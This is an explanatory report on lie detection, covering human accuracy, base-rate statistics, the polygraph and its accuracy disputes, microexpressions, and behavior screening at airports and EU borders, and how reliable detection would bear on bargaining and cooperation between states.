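# How reliable lie detection by machine would change cooperation between people and between states

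## What does it mean to detect a lie, and how is accuracy measured?

Lie detection is the attempt to judge, from a person's behavior, body or words, whether they believe what they are saying. Most of it happens without equipment. As the psychologists Bond and DePaulo (2006) note in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, American courts leave the job to jurors, and judges instruct them to consider a witness's demeanor and manner of testifying. Examiners began using instruments in the 20th century with the polygraph, which records heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and changes in the skin while a person answers questions. Researchers have since tried to detect lies from faces, voices and brain scans and, most recently, with AI systems.

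A reliable detector would matter for cooperation because people and states often have to rely on statements they cannot check. A house seller knows the lowest price she would accept, but the buyer does not. A government knows how hard it is prepared to fight. Economists call this private information, and people who have it can often gain in bargaining by misstating it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats it as one of two main reasons why rational states fight even though some settlement would leave both sides better off than war. The other is the commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal they would prefer to war, but at least one would later have reason to break it and no higher authority can enforce it. A lie detector would mainly help with private information. It could expose a government that claims to be readier to fight than it is. But a government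 that sincerely promises today to leave a weaker neighbor alone would pass the test, and could still attack if the balance of power shifted next year.

### Lies, mistakes and misleading truths

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made so that someone else will believe it. This is close to the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). Under this definition, a false statement is not a lie if the speaker believes it. An official who announces that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, has not lied even if the weapons do not exist. A founder who has deceived himself into thinking that his product works is also not lying when he says it does.

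A lie can also happen to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a wanted comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks he is sending them to the wrong place, but they find the comrade there. A perfect lie detector would have flagged the prisoner's answer as a lie. If the interrogators had concluded from this that the comrade was not in the cemetery, they would have been wrong.

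Deception includes more than lying. To deceive people is to intentionally cause them to believe something false, and a person can do that without making any statement, for instance by wearing a police uniform as a disguise. A person can also deceive with a true statement, which philosophers call paltering. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and Mary replies that he has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. A detector that tests only whether Mary believes her own words would not detect a lie. John would have to ask whether she saw her ex-boyfriend yesterday and insist on a yes or no, so the detector's value depends a good deal on who chooses the questions.

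Bargaining is a harder case. "That is the highest I can go" is often untrue, and both negotiators may know that such remarks are normal in bargaining. The philosopher Thomas Carson argues that the remark is not a lie between two hardened negotiators, because neither of them vouches for its truth. On the traditional definition, it is a lie whenever the speaker means the other side to believe it. The label matters little to someone using a detector, because the speaker disbelieves the statement either way and the other side wants to know the real limit.

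### What a detector measures

Lie detectors measure something that their designers expect to accompany lying, and a person or a program then infers the lie from that measurement. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of the US National Research Council, describes the presumed chain for the polygraph: lying causes psychological arousal, which causes physiological arousal, which the machine records and scoring turns into a verdict. Any of these links can fail. People's bodies respond differently to the same state of mind, and there is little evidence that lying has the same psychological meaning for everyone. A truthful person may also be as aroused as a liar, if only from fear of not being believed.

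Other methods rely on different signs of lying. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, describe seven theories of deception, several of which specify how liars should give themselves away. The oldest, from the psychologist Paul Ekman, holds that liars leak emotion through fleeting facial expressions. A later one adds mental effort and the strain of controlling one's behavior. Some newer approaches analyze wording instead of the body. One predicts that honest people will offer details that somebody could check, while liars will offer details that nobody can. Recognition tests measure reactions to a fact that only a guilty person would know. All these methods share the polygraph's weakness in some form. One that detects mental effort, for example, may miss a well-rehearsed lie and flag a truthful answer to a difficult question.

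### How well people do without help

The natural benchmark for a machine is an ordinary, unaided person. Bond and DePaulo pooled 206 research documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were telling the truth. In a typical experiment, 41 judges each assessed 16 statements, most of them no longer than about a minute. Usually half the statements were lies, so guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. The judges averaged 54 percent. They correctly identified 61 percent of truths and 48 percent of lies, because they leaned toward calling statements true.

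That average is unusually stable. In *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*, Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021) point out that it stays a little above chance whatever the stakes of the lie or the expertise of the judge, and that results far from 54 percent come from experiments with few judgments. They also object to treating 54 percent as chance, because judges differ so little from one another that even a small edge is statistically reliable. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a reanalysis of 14 experiments with 32,776 judgments, also describes human performance as poor in absolute terms but substantially better than chance. The absolute figure matters more to a negotiator deciding whether to sign a contract, who gets one impression of one counterpart and, on these numbers, is wrong nearly half the time.

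The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains why people miss so many lies with truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what they hear unless something prompts them to doubt it. This usually serves them well because most communication is honest. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that experiments overstate how alert people are to lies, because asking them to rate someone's honesty already puts lying in mind. Without any prompt, he writes, accuracy at catching lies approaches zero. His favorite example is the research assistant who poses as a fellow subject, whom real subjects almost never suspect, though they also have very little reason to. Making people suspicious does not make them more accurate overall, because they catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths, and the two changes cancel out. Bond and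 DePaulo similarly found that in studies where judges caught more of the lies, they recognized fewer of the truths.

Levine and Street's *Lie–truth judgments* compares this theory with a rival in which people are Bayesian reasoners who make the best of whatever information they have. The two theories make many of the same predictions about behavior, so the choice between them does not much affect the baseline.

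Researchers also disagree about whether people miss lies because they look for the wrong signs or because good signs barely exist. Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested both explanations in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* Levine reports that they found people rely more on the more informative signs, which suggests that good signs are scarce. If so, a machine trained on the same signs has limited room to improve on people, unless it can detect signs too faint for them to notice.

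Levine, Daiku and Masip cite an estimate that speakers vary about seven times as much in how easy they are to read as judges vary in skill. Some people lie smoothly, and some honest people are so awkward that almost everybody doubts them. Levine thinks judges score a few points above chance because a small number of very bad liars give themselves away. In everyday life, he adds, people discover most lies afterwards, through evidence or a confession, and very few by watching the speaker. The usefulness of a lie detector therefore depends on how it compares with inspections, audits and waiting for evidence to emerge, as well as with a person watching the speaker.

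### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

Measuring a lie detector's accuracy requires ground truth, which is independent knowledge of who lied. Experimenters have it because they arrange the lies, though such lies seldom carry the consequences of real ones. Outside the laboratory it is often missing, and sometimes the people running a test have not settled what they are testing for. The National Research Council gives an example from polygraph screening at the US Department of Energy. Of the first 2,000 employees tested, 85 reacted strongly to the security questions and were cleared after admitting minor infractions. Those 85 were false alarms if the test was meant to find serious breaches. If it was meant to find any infraction, they were correct detections, but every employee who had committed an infraction and passed was a miss. Officials told the Council's committee that almost everyone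 with a security clearance had committed at least one infraction.

When we know which statements are lies, two numbers describe how well a detector performs. The hit rate is the share of lies that it flags as lies. The false alarm rate is the share of true statements that it wrongly flags. Both are needed because a detector that flags every statement has a perfect hit rate. The unaided judges in Bond and DePaulo's review had a hit rate of about 48 percent and a false alarm rate of about 39 percent.

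Levine and his colleague Hee Sun Park express the overall percentage of correct verdicts as accuracy on truths times the share of truths, plus accuracy on lies times the share of lies. The percentage therefore depends on the mix of truths and lies in the sample. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied this mix in three experiments and found that accuracy changed linearly with it, as the formula predicts. If 99 statements in 100 are true, a person who believes everything is right 99 percent of the time but never catches a lie.

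The user of a detector usually wants to know something else again: now that it has flagged this statement, how likely is the statement to be a lie? That depends on the base rate, the share of the people or statements tested that are in fact deceptive. Write *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false alarm rate and *b* for the base rate. Bayes' rule then gives:

**chance that a flagged statement is a lie = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))**

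The share of a lie detector's flags that are correct depends on how common lying is. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of lies, has a false alarm rate of 10 percent, and is used on 1,000 people who each make one statement. If half of them lie, it flags 450 liars and 50 honest people, so 90 percent of its flags are correct. If one in a hundred lies, it flags 9 of the 10 liars and 99 of the 990 honest people, so about 8 percent of its flags are correct.

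| Base rate of lies | Chance that a flag from this detector is right | Chance that a statement it clears is a lie | Chance that an unaided person's verdict of "lie" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 55% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Different kinds of deal belong in different rows of the table. Negotiators commonly misstate their limits, so a flag on a claimed final offer could be strong evidence of a lie. Officials hiding a treaty violation are presumably much rarer among those an inspector might question, so most flags there would fall on honest people. At a base rate of 1 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent, raising the hit rate from 90 to 100 percent increases the chance that a flag is right only from 8 to 9 percent. For nine in ten flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent.

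Testing people twice helps most when the second test measures something different from the first. If the errors on the two tests were independent, two flags in a row at a base rate of 1 percent would be right 45 percent of the time. But the errors probably would not be independent, because an honest person whose nerves set off the first test is likely to set off the second, much as an awkward truth-teller strikes one judge after another as a liar.

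Most detectors produce a score, so their hit rate and false alarm rate also depend on the threshold someone chooses for counting a score as a lie. Lowering the threshold catches more liars but also flags more honest people. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under that curve is the accuracy index. The index equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true statement. It is 0.5 for a detector that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On a standard statistical model, the index is about 0.96 for the detector with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate, and about 0.56 for the average unaided person.

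Because the index depends on neither the threshold nor the base rate, it is the fairest way to compare two instruments, but it cannot be used to interpret a particular flag. In a National Research Council illustration, a test with an index of 0.90 catches 80 percent of spies with a false alarm rate of about 16 percent at one threshold, and 20 percent of spies with a rate of about 0.4 percent at another. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Two parties to a deal may well disagree about that, because the side asking the questions has more to fear from missed lies and the side answering them bears the false alarms.

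## How accurate is the polygraph, and why is it still used?

Researchers have studied the polygraph for about a century, and governments still rely on it. In experiments it detects lies much better than unaided people do, with an accuracy index usually between about 0.8 and 0.9, compared with 0.56 for people. Scientists and polygraph examiners disagree about how much of that advantage remains outside experiments. Examiners also value the polygraph because people who believe in it often confess, which has little to do with its accuracy.

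### How the polygraph spread

The idea of reading a secret from the pulse is ancient. Trovillo (1939), in *A History of Lie Detection*, retells the story of Erasistratus, a Greek physician who felt a prince's pulse race during talk of his stepmother and concluded that the prince was in love with her. The modern test began with William Marston, who published work on blood pressure and deception in 1917. He inflated a pressure cuff repeatedly during questioning and took a reading each time. In 1921 John Larson, a medical student working for the police in Berkeley, California, read an article by Marston and built a portable machine that recorded several bodily signs at once. He soon used it to find a thief in a university dormitory. Leonarde Keeler, who had seen Larson's interrogations as a high school student, built an improved version and spent eight years using it on criminal suspects in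 Chicago.

Keeler argued that no instrument deserved to be called a lie detector, any more than a stethoscope deserved to be called an appendicitis detector. He said the examiner had to diagnose deception from symptoms, as a doctor diagnoses an illness.

American courts were skeptical from the start. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a murder defendant wanted the jury to hear that he had passed Marston's test. The court refused because the method lacked general acceptance among scientists. According to *Does the Polygraph Work*, a defense of the test on a British polygraph website, courts later used this "general acceptance" standard to keep out polygraph evidence as well.

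Government agencies and employers were more enthusiastic. Federal agencies conducted about 7,000 examinations in 1973 and 23,000 in 1982, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983). Almost half of the 1982 tests took place at the National Security Agency. The Reagan administration then proposed to test more employees with access to secrets and to penalize those who refused. A congressional committee asked the Office, which advised Congress on science, whether the test worked. The Office found that polygraphs detected deception better than chance in criminal investigations, but with error rates that could be considered significant. In the 24 studies it accepted, examiners correctly identified between about 35 and 100 percent of guilty people. It found only four studies relevant to security screening, all with serious flaws.

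Private employers were giving roughly a million screening tests a year before Congress ended most of them with the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which forbids most private employers to require a lie detector test. The Act exempts government agencies, some security and pharmaceutical jobs, and investigations of a specific economic loss. Even when a test is allowed, an employer may not punish someone based on a polygraph result alone.

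In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that bars polygraph evidence from military trials, citing the lack of scientific consensus on its reliability. About half the states, however, admit polygraph results if both sides agree beforehand. *The Limits of the Polygraph*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that no research shows such an agreement makes the test more accurate. The same objection would apply if two governments agreed to test each other's officials. New Mexico has admitted results without such an agreement since 1975, but it requires people to disclose every polygraph test they have ever taken, so that a defendant can't take several and show the court only the one he passed.

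### How the comparison question test works

Examiners around the world mostly use the comparison question test. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, an examination normally lasts one to three hours, most of it spent talking. In an opening interview, the examiner reviews the questions with the person and tries to persuade them that any lie will be obvious. This is supposed to calm honest people and frighten liars. The examiner then fits tubes around the chest and abdomen to record breathing, a cuff around the arm for blood pressure, and electrodes on the fingers for sweat.

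The list of questions mixes three types. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* illustrates them with a shop robbery:

- A relevant question concerns the crime: "Did you rob the Mart last night?"
- A comparison question concerns some vaguer wrongdoing: "Did you ever take something that did not belong to you?"
- A neutral question concerns nothing sensitive, such as where the person has lived.

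Comparison questions are so broad that almost anyone who answers "no" is lying or at least unsure. The robber should react more strongly to the question about the robbery, because that lie could send him to prison, while an innocent person should react more strongly to the comparison question, because it is the only one she is lying or unsure about. The examiner goes through the list several times, pausing between questions for the body to settle. In one common scoring system, the examiner scores the difference between the reactions to each relevant question and a comparison question from −3 to +3, then adds up the scores to reach a verdict of deceptive, truthful or inconclusive.

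This design is better than measuring arousal alone because it compares a nervous person's responses with each other. But it depends on innocent people worrying more about a vague question than about a direct accusation. An innocent suspect can easily tell which question matters, and she may fear that the examiner will not believe her. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may react like liars when others already believe they are guilty, or when they belong to a stigmatized group. An official answering questions from a hostile government would be in a similar position.

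Researchers don't agree on why the polygraph works as well as it does. Its defenders note that doctors used aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood it. They add that the test separates liars from truth-tellers even in experiments where people have nothing to lose, so fear of being caught cannot be the whole explanation. But if nobody knows why the test works, it is hard to predict when it will fail, and laboratory results are less reliable evidence of how a frightened suspect or a trained diplomat will respond.

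### How the concealed information test works

The concealed information test uses the same sensors to look for recognition. Suppose the robber took a watch and the police have kept secret which one. The examiner shows the suspect a series of watches. If he is the robber, he should react more strongly to the one he stole. An innocent suspect can't tell which watch matters, so she should react to all of them in much the same way, however nervous she is.

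*Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* describes a four-part test about a mock theft. Each part contained an opening item, four neutral items and one key item that only the thief should recognize. If an innocent person is equally likely to react most strongly to any of the last five items, she has a 1/5 chance of reacting most strongly to the key item in one part, and a (1/5)⁴, or 0.16 percent, chance of doing so in all four. That would be the false alarm rate for an examiner who flags only people who react this way in all four parts. At a base rate of 1 percent, about 72 percent of the people flagged would be guilty, even if this strict rule caught only 40 percent of culprits. The figure was 8 percent for the detector in the previous section, which had a 90 percent hit rate and a 10 percent false alarm rate.

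Adding more parts to the concealed information test lowers its false alarm rate further. Many scientists prefer it mainly because the comparison question test has no equivalent way to reduce false alarms. The concealed information test also does well in the laboratory, where a meta-analysis of 80 studies with 5,198 participants found an accuracy index of about 0.95 under the best conditions.

The calculation no longer holds if innocent suspects have learned the key details from the news or from earlier questioning, or if the culprit has forgotten a detail or never noticed it. The police also need several suitable details, which they seldom have. Japan is the only country that uses the test widely in criminal investigations. Even there, police use it in only about 0.6 percent of cases, according to Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question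 polygraph test*. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* counted only two published studies of the test's accuracy in real investigations, and Honts and colleagues say that the field data show high rates of missed culprits.

The need for secret details also limits how much the test could help cooperation. A buyer who already knew the seller's lowest price would not need to test her for it. In its standard form, the test could help an inspector find out whether an official knows about a particular hidden laboratory, but only if the inspector already has good reason to think it exists.

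### What the National Research Council found

In 2003 the National Research Council based its estimate of polygraph accuracy on 57 studies. Fifty were laboratory studies, with 52 sets of results from 3,099 examinations, and seven were field studies, with 582 tests from real cases. The median accuracy index was 0.86 in the laboratory and 0.89 in the field. The median was slightly higher for concealed information tests (0.88) than for comparison question tests (0.85), but the difference was not statistically significant.

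Under the standard statistical model, an index of 0.86 corresponds to catching about 78 percent of liars while wrongly flagging about 22 percent of honest people. Individual studies varied widely around that median. Among studies where the test wrongly flagged roughly 10 percent of honest people, it caught between 43 and 100 percent of liars, and the Council had little success explaining why. More recent studies did not show better accuracy than older ones.

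The Council thought these figures were almost certainly too high. Most of the relevant studies fell below the standard that American science agencies normally require for funding. In the laboratory, skilled examiners tested students and other volunteers about a clear-cut recent event, usually a mock crime. Only one laboratory study had results that mattered for the participants' future, and it was too small to be informative. In the field, examiners often knew the evidence beforehand, which could affect how they conducted the test. The Council also noted that medical diagnostic tests seldom perform as well in ordinary use as in their first trials. It added that training the people being tested can lower accuracy, which is a particular problem with spies because they have the motive and resources to get such training.

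It concluded that tests about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection," at least among people not trained to beat the test. Screening tests, which ask employees general questions when nobody suspects them of anything in particular, are almost certainly less accurate, partly because an employee may not know whether some minor lapse counts as a violation. Very few of the employees screened have committed the offenses the test is meant to detect, so a failed test is even weaker evidence of guilt.

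To show the problem with screening, the Council imagined 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. It generously assumed an accuracy index of 0.90 and calculated the results at two thresholds. The last two rows of the table below follow from its figures.

| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
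| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.08% |

At the first threshold, the agency has to investigate 1,606 people to find 8 spies, or about 200 loyal employees for each spy. If the index were 0.86, the laboratory median, it would have to investigate roughly 2,500 loyal employees to catch the same 8. At the second threshold the investigation is manageable, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The test still classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but clearing everyone without a test would be correct for 99.9 percent. A pass at this threshold is also weak evidence of loyalty, since it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 0.1 percent to 0.08 percent.

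The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it for screening in federal agencies. Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a better test for the people who are flagged. The Council pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up. If agencies used it anyway, it said, a failed test should only trigger an investigation and never be the basis for a decision about someone's job.

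### The dispute over 90 percent

The polygraph profession claims higher accuracy. The American Polygraph Association (2011) required tests used as evidence to average at least 90 percent accuracy, with no more than 20 percent inconclusive. Its survey of the research found an average accuracy of 89 percent for tests about a single incident and 85 percent for tests covering several issues. These averages leave out inconclusive results. About 11 percent of the single-incident tests were inconclusive, so about 79 percent of the people tested received a correct verdict.

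In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reviewed the research published since the Council's report and rejected the claim of 90 percent accuracy. They concluded that the quality of the studies had changed little, that the test's true error rate was still unknown, and that the Council's conclusions still stood.

A central problem in measuring the polygraph's accuracy is establishing who lied in real cases. Researchers often rely on confessions, but examiners usually obtain these by interrogating people who have just failed the test. Suppose a theft has two suspects, one guilty and one innocent, and the polygraph is no better than a coin flip. The examiner tests the suspects one at a time and interrogates the first who fails. If this is the thief, he may confess, which also clears the other suspect. If it is the innocent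 suspect, she does not confess and the case stays unsolved. If the thief passes, nobody interrogates him. In the cases with confessions, therefore, every thief failed and every innocent person who took the test passed, so a researcher who studies only those cases will find the test 100 percent accurate.

The same process can mislead examiners about their own skill, because they rarely hear about their mistakes. According to an article in Skeptical Inquirer (2005), one examiner told the Minnesota legislature in 1975 that he had given more than 20,000 tests and had "never been shown to have made a mistake."

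Honts and colleagues regard this argument as speculation. They pooled 138 sets of results, more than twice as many as the Council had used, and measured accuracy as a correlation between verdicts and the truth, where 1 is perfect. The average was 0.69, equivalent to an accuracy index of about 0.91. Accuracy was higher in real cases than in laboratory studies and rose with people's motivation, which counts against the worry that the test works only when little is at stake. Defenders also cite two field studies that established guilt without relying on confessions. The correlations in those studies were 0.80 and 0.72, close to the field average of 0.76.

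Those two studies are the best reply to the confession argument, and they make it hard to believe that the polygraph does no better than chance. But two studies cannot show how much confessions inflate the results of the other field studies. Honts and colleagues also deliberately included studies that earlier reviewers had rejected as substandard, so their larger sample does not settle the dispute about quality. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. One of the three researchers on the Honts paper worked for Converus, a company that sells lie detection tests, and Ben-Shakhar is a leading researcher on the rival concealed information test.

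The two sides report fairly similar research figures, an index of 0.86 or 0.89 versus 0.91, and mostly disagree about whether such figures apply to ordinary practice. *Lie Detection*, a later review of the whole field in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, judges that detection rates for every method remain well below the legal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. For screening, the dispute hardly matters because the base rate is so low, and *Does the Polygraph Work* concedes that the Council's pessimism is most justified there.

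### Why agencies still use it

American agencies have not given up on screening. In August 2026 investigators gave polygraph tests to about 50 members of the Joint Staff, who support the country's most senior military officers, while hunting for leaks to journalists. Loving (2026), in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*, reports that the leaks included information about the Iran war and a shortage of munitions. Some of the country's highest-ranking military officials also took tests, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*. The Pentagon is also modernizing its polygraph program, as Sternstein (2026) reports in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of loyalty?*

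The Office of Technology Assessment considered this kind of "dragnet" in 1983 and found no direct research on whether it worked. If one of the 50 had leaked and the test matched the median accuracy the Council found in laboratory studies, about 11 honest people would fail, and the leaker would have a 22 percent chance of passing. The Office also warned that penalties for refusing a test could make its results less reliable, because the method depends on willing cooperation. O'Neill, who spent 27 years at the CIA, calls the tests "more theater than fact" in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026).

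A polygraph test can elicit admissions even if it detects lies poorly. Many people make admissions before the test because they expect it to expose them, or afterwards because the examiner tells them they have failed. Keeler and his associates reported confessions from 75 percent of the suspects whose records indicated deception. In a 1980 survey by a US intelligence committee, the polygraph was rated the most productive method used in background investigations. The National Research Council accepted that polygraph screening probably has some value in eliciting admissions, and that it may also deter employees from breaking the rules and discourage untrustworthy people from applying.

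This claim is about the polygraph's usefulness, not its validity, which is whether its verdicts are correct. A fake test could also draw out admissions if people believed in it. The Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school, notes that nearly all states allow police to lie to suspects about lie detector results, or about whether there was a test at all, to get a confession. A high confession rate is therefore evidence that people fear the test or that the examiner is a good interrogator, but only weak evidence that the polygraph can tell who is lying.

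The two goals can also conflict. An agency that mainly wants admissions has a reason to fail many people, because each failure lets it question someone harder. *Does the Polygraph Work* describes an FBI screening policy that counted inconclusive results as deceptive, under which only about 17 percent of innocent people avoided interrogation.

An employer or a police force can use a test in this way because it has power over the person being tested. Parties to a deal usually lack that power and mainly need a good reason to trust someone who passes, so the polygraph's accuracy matters more to them. The base rate may also be more favorable than in the search for spies. Suppose half of all claimed final offers are false. The claims an unaided person accepts would then be false about 46 percent of the time. A polygraph with the median accuracy found in the Council's laboratory studies would reduce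 that to about 22 percent. That would help a negotiator, but the Council's studies dealt with specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, and their accuracy may not carry over to people whose work involves regular bluffing.

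## Do faces, voices or brain scans give liars away?

So far nobody has shown that faces, voices or brain scans reliably reveal real lies. A polygraph examination takes hours, and the person has to agree to wear the sensors, so governments have long wanted a quicker method, such as a sign of lying that an observer or a camera could detect across a table, perhaps without the speaker knowing. Researchers have also looked for lies in the brain, hoping they would be harder to disguise there. Faces and voices carry very little information about lying, and governments that based screening programs on them have gained little. Brain scans do better in the laboratory, but most of the lies in those experiments were ones that the researchers had told people to tell.

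### The theory of microexpressions

A microexpression is a facial expression of emotion that lasts between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second. Haggard and Isaacs described them in 1966, after noticing them in films of psychotherapy sessions. Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen reported them again in 1974, when they went through interviews with depressed hospital patients frame by frame. The usual explanation is that the brain controls the face through two pathways, one for deliberate movements and one for spontaneous emotional ones. Someone who tries to hide a strong emotion uses both at once, and the spontaneous expression may show briefly.

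Ekman and Friesen also developed the Facial Action Coding System, published in 1978, which breaks expressions down into small muscle movements called action units. Fear, for example, involves seven of them. A trained coder can record these movements from slowed-down video, and software can now do much of this work.

Inferring a lie from a hidden emotion takes several more steps, which Burgoon (2018) lists in *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar*. Lying has to cause a negative emotion, and that emotion has to produce a recognizable expression that the liar cannot suppress. The expression also has to be common among liars and rare among honest people. Burgoon finds problems at every step. Liars may feel little if the stakes are low, or they may enjoy getting away with it. Emotions also don't correspond neatly to expressions. In one experiment, people watched the scene in *The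 Shining* in which Jack Nicholson attacks a bathroom door with an axe. Eleven reported feeling surprise, but none of them showed the standard expression for it.

### How often microexpressions occur

Porter and ten Brinke (2008) made the first thorough count of microexpressions in *Reading Between the Lies*. They showed people disgusting, sad, frightening, happy and neutral images and asked them to respond with either a genuine or a false expression. They analyzed 697 expressions frame by frame, 104,550 frames in all. Microexpressions appeared in 2 percent of the expressions, and about 22 percent of the participants showed at least one. None involved the whole face.

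Porter and ten Brinke had participants fake feelings about pictures. Every participant showed an expression inconsistent with the one they were supposed to be making at least once, but these slips usually lasted longer than a microexpression. Untrained observers still did only slightly better than chance at telling genuine expressions from false ones. Faking a feeling about a picture is also quite different from lying about a fact.

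The same researchers later studied real, high-stakes lies in televised appeals for the return of missing people, some of which were made by people who were lying. Burgoon reports that they found six microexpressions among the liars and eight among the honest pleaders. Longer expressions were more informative, because the liars reproduced grief less well than the honest pleaders and let slip more signs of happiness. So the face may carry some information about this kind of lie, but microexpressions were too rare to be useful and did not identify the liars.

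Other signs of lying are also weak. A 2003 meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and colleagues covered 158 possible cues to deception, including gaze, fidgeting, tone of voice and the amount of detail in a story. For the typical cue, liars and truth-tellers differed by about a tenth of a standard deviation. A detector relying on one such cue would have an accuracy index of about 0.53, barely above chance. Some popular beliefs are backwards. Experiments suggest that liars move less than truth-tellers, though people expect them to fidget.

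Some evidence does link microexpressions to lying. Matsumoto and Hwang (2018), in *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent*, argue that earlier studies may have missed the effect because they defined microexpressions too narrowly. They coded the faces of people in a mock crime experiment, tried several limits on how long a microexpression could last, and concluded that microexpressions did separate liars from truth-tellers. But trying several limits makes a positive result by chance more likely, so somebody would need to repeat the study with the limit fixed in advance. Both researchers are also affiliated with Humintell, which sells training in reading microexpressions.

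Burgoon is defending her own theory that liars under pressure tend to freeze, and that a detector should look for missing movement. Her objections to microexpressions are based on other people's counts, so they hold even if she is wrong about freezing.

Ekman replies, in part, that his critics have tested a claim he does not make. He writes in *Telling Lies* that no expression is in itself a sign of lying. In his account, a microexpression shows a concealed emotion, and the questioner still has to find out why the person concealed it. He also says that the absence of a microexpression does not show honesty, and that most laboratory lies matter too little to stir strong feelings. The last point is fair, but the people who lied in the appeals for missing people had a great deal at stake. His other points make the method safer to use but also less useful. For example, an honest diplomat who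 is afraid of being disbelieved has good reason to hide her fear, so detecting it would not show whether she was lying.

Ekman's company also sells a training program for spotting microexpressions. *Quest for Truth* (Keller-McNulty, 2008), a study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, examined the program. It flashes a full-strength expression briefly on an otherwise neutral face and asks the trainee to name it. Trainees get better at this, but they are learning to recognize obvious expressions quickly, and real ones are often partial or faint. When Sarah Jordan and colleagues tested the program in 2019, people who had taken it were no better at detecting lies than people who had taken a fake course or no course at all.

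### Behavior detection at US airports

The United States tried reading faces and behavior on a large scale. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport checkpoints, began testing a program called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) in 2003 and took it nationwide in 2007. By 2012 the program had about 3,000 behavior detection officers at 176 airports and had cost about $900 million, according to *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

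The officers worked in pairs and watched passengers in line, usually for less than 30 seconds each. They gave points for signs of stress, fear or deception, and their training covered 94 such signs. A passenger with enough points got a pat-down, a bag search and an interview disguised as casual conversation. If the passenger gained more points during this stage, the officers called the police.

GAO found no good evidence that the method worked. It reviewed four meta-analyses, covering more than 400 studies, in which people judged deception from behavior about as badly as the judges in Bond and DePaulo's review. The officers also seemed to apply different standards. In 160 hours of work, some referred nobody and others referred as many as 26 people. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said colleagues could interpret some of the signs differently.

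The government had one study that favored the program. The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, compared passengers whom officers had picked out by their behavior with passengers chosen at random. The behavioral method was between 4 and 52 times as likely to find a high-risk passenger, depending on the definition of high risk. But the comparison was not fair. Officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random and may have searched them less carefully. The random passengers also started with few or no points, while those chosen for their behavior had already passed the first threshold. They therefore needed fewer extra points to be referred to the police, and only passengers referred to the police could be arrested.

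People counted as "high-risk" if they had a fake document or a seriously prohibited item, or if the police arrested them, whether or not they were terrorists. Most of the people arrested after behavioral referrals had outstanding warrants, were drunk, were behaving badly or were suspected of entering the country illegally. Burgoon cites testimony to Congress that only 0.6 percent of 61,000 referrals in 2011 and 2012 ended in an arrest, which would be about 370 people. Keller-McNulty had already asked, about an earlier set of arrests, whether the police would do any worse if they stopped people at random in an American city.

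In a study of a similar program in another country, passengers selected for their behavior were more likely than random passengers to be sent for further questioning. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with passengers who looked similar. The researchers concluded that the program's apparent success owed more to profiling than to behavior.

GAO recommended that TSA limit spending on the program until it had scientific evidence that the method worked. The Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation, partly because it disputed GAO's analysis of the behavioral signs, so GAO took the matter to Congress. Even a much better method would have flagged far more innocent passengers than dangerous ones, because about 1.3 billion passengers went through the program's checkpoints in two years and very few of them posed a threat.

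### An automated border guard in Europe

The European Union paid for an automated version in a project called iBorderCtrl, which cost about €4.5 million. Travelers answered questions from an animated border guard on their own computers while software analyzed their faces through the webcam. Border guards then saw a score. Security agencies in Hungary, Greece and Latvia took part in the voluntary pilot.

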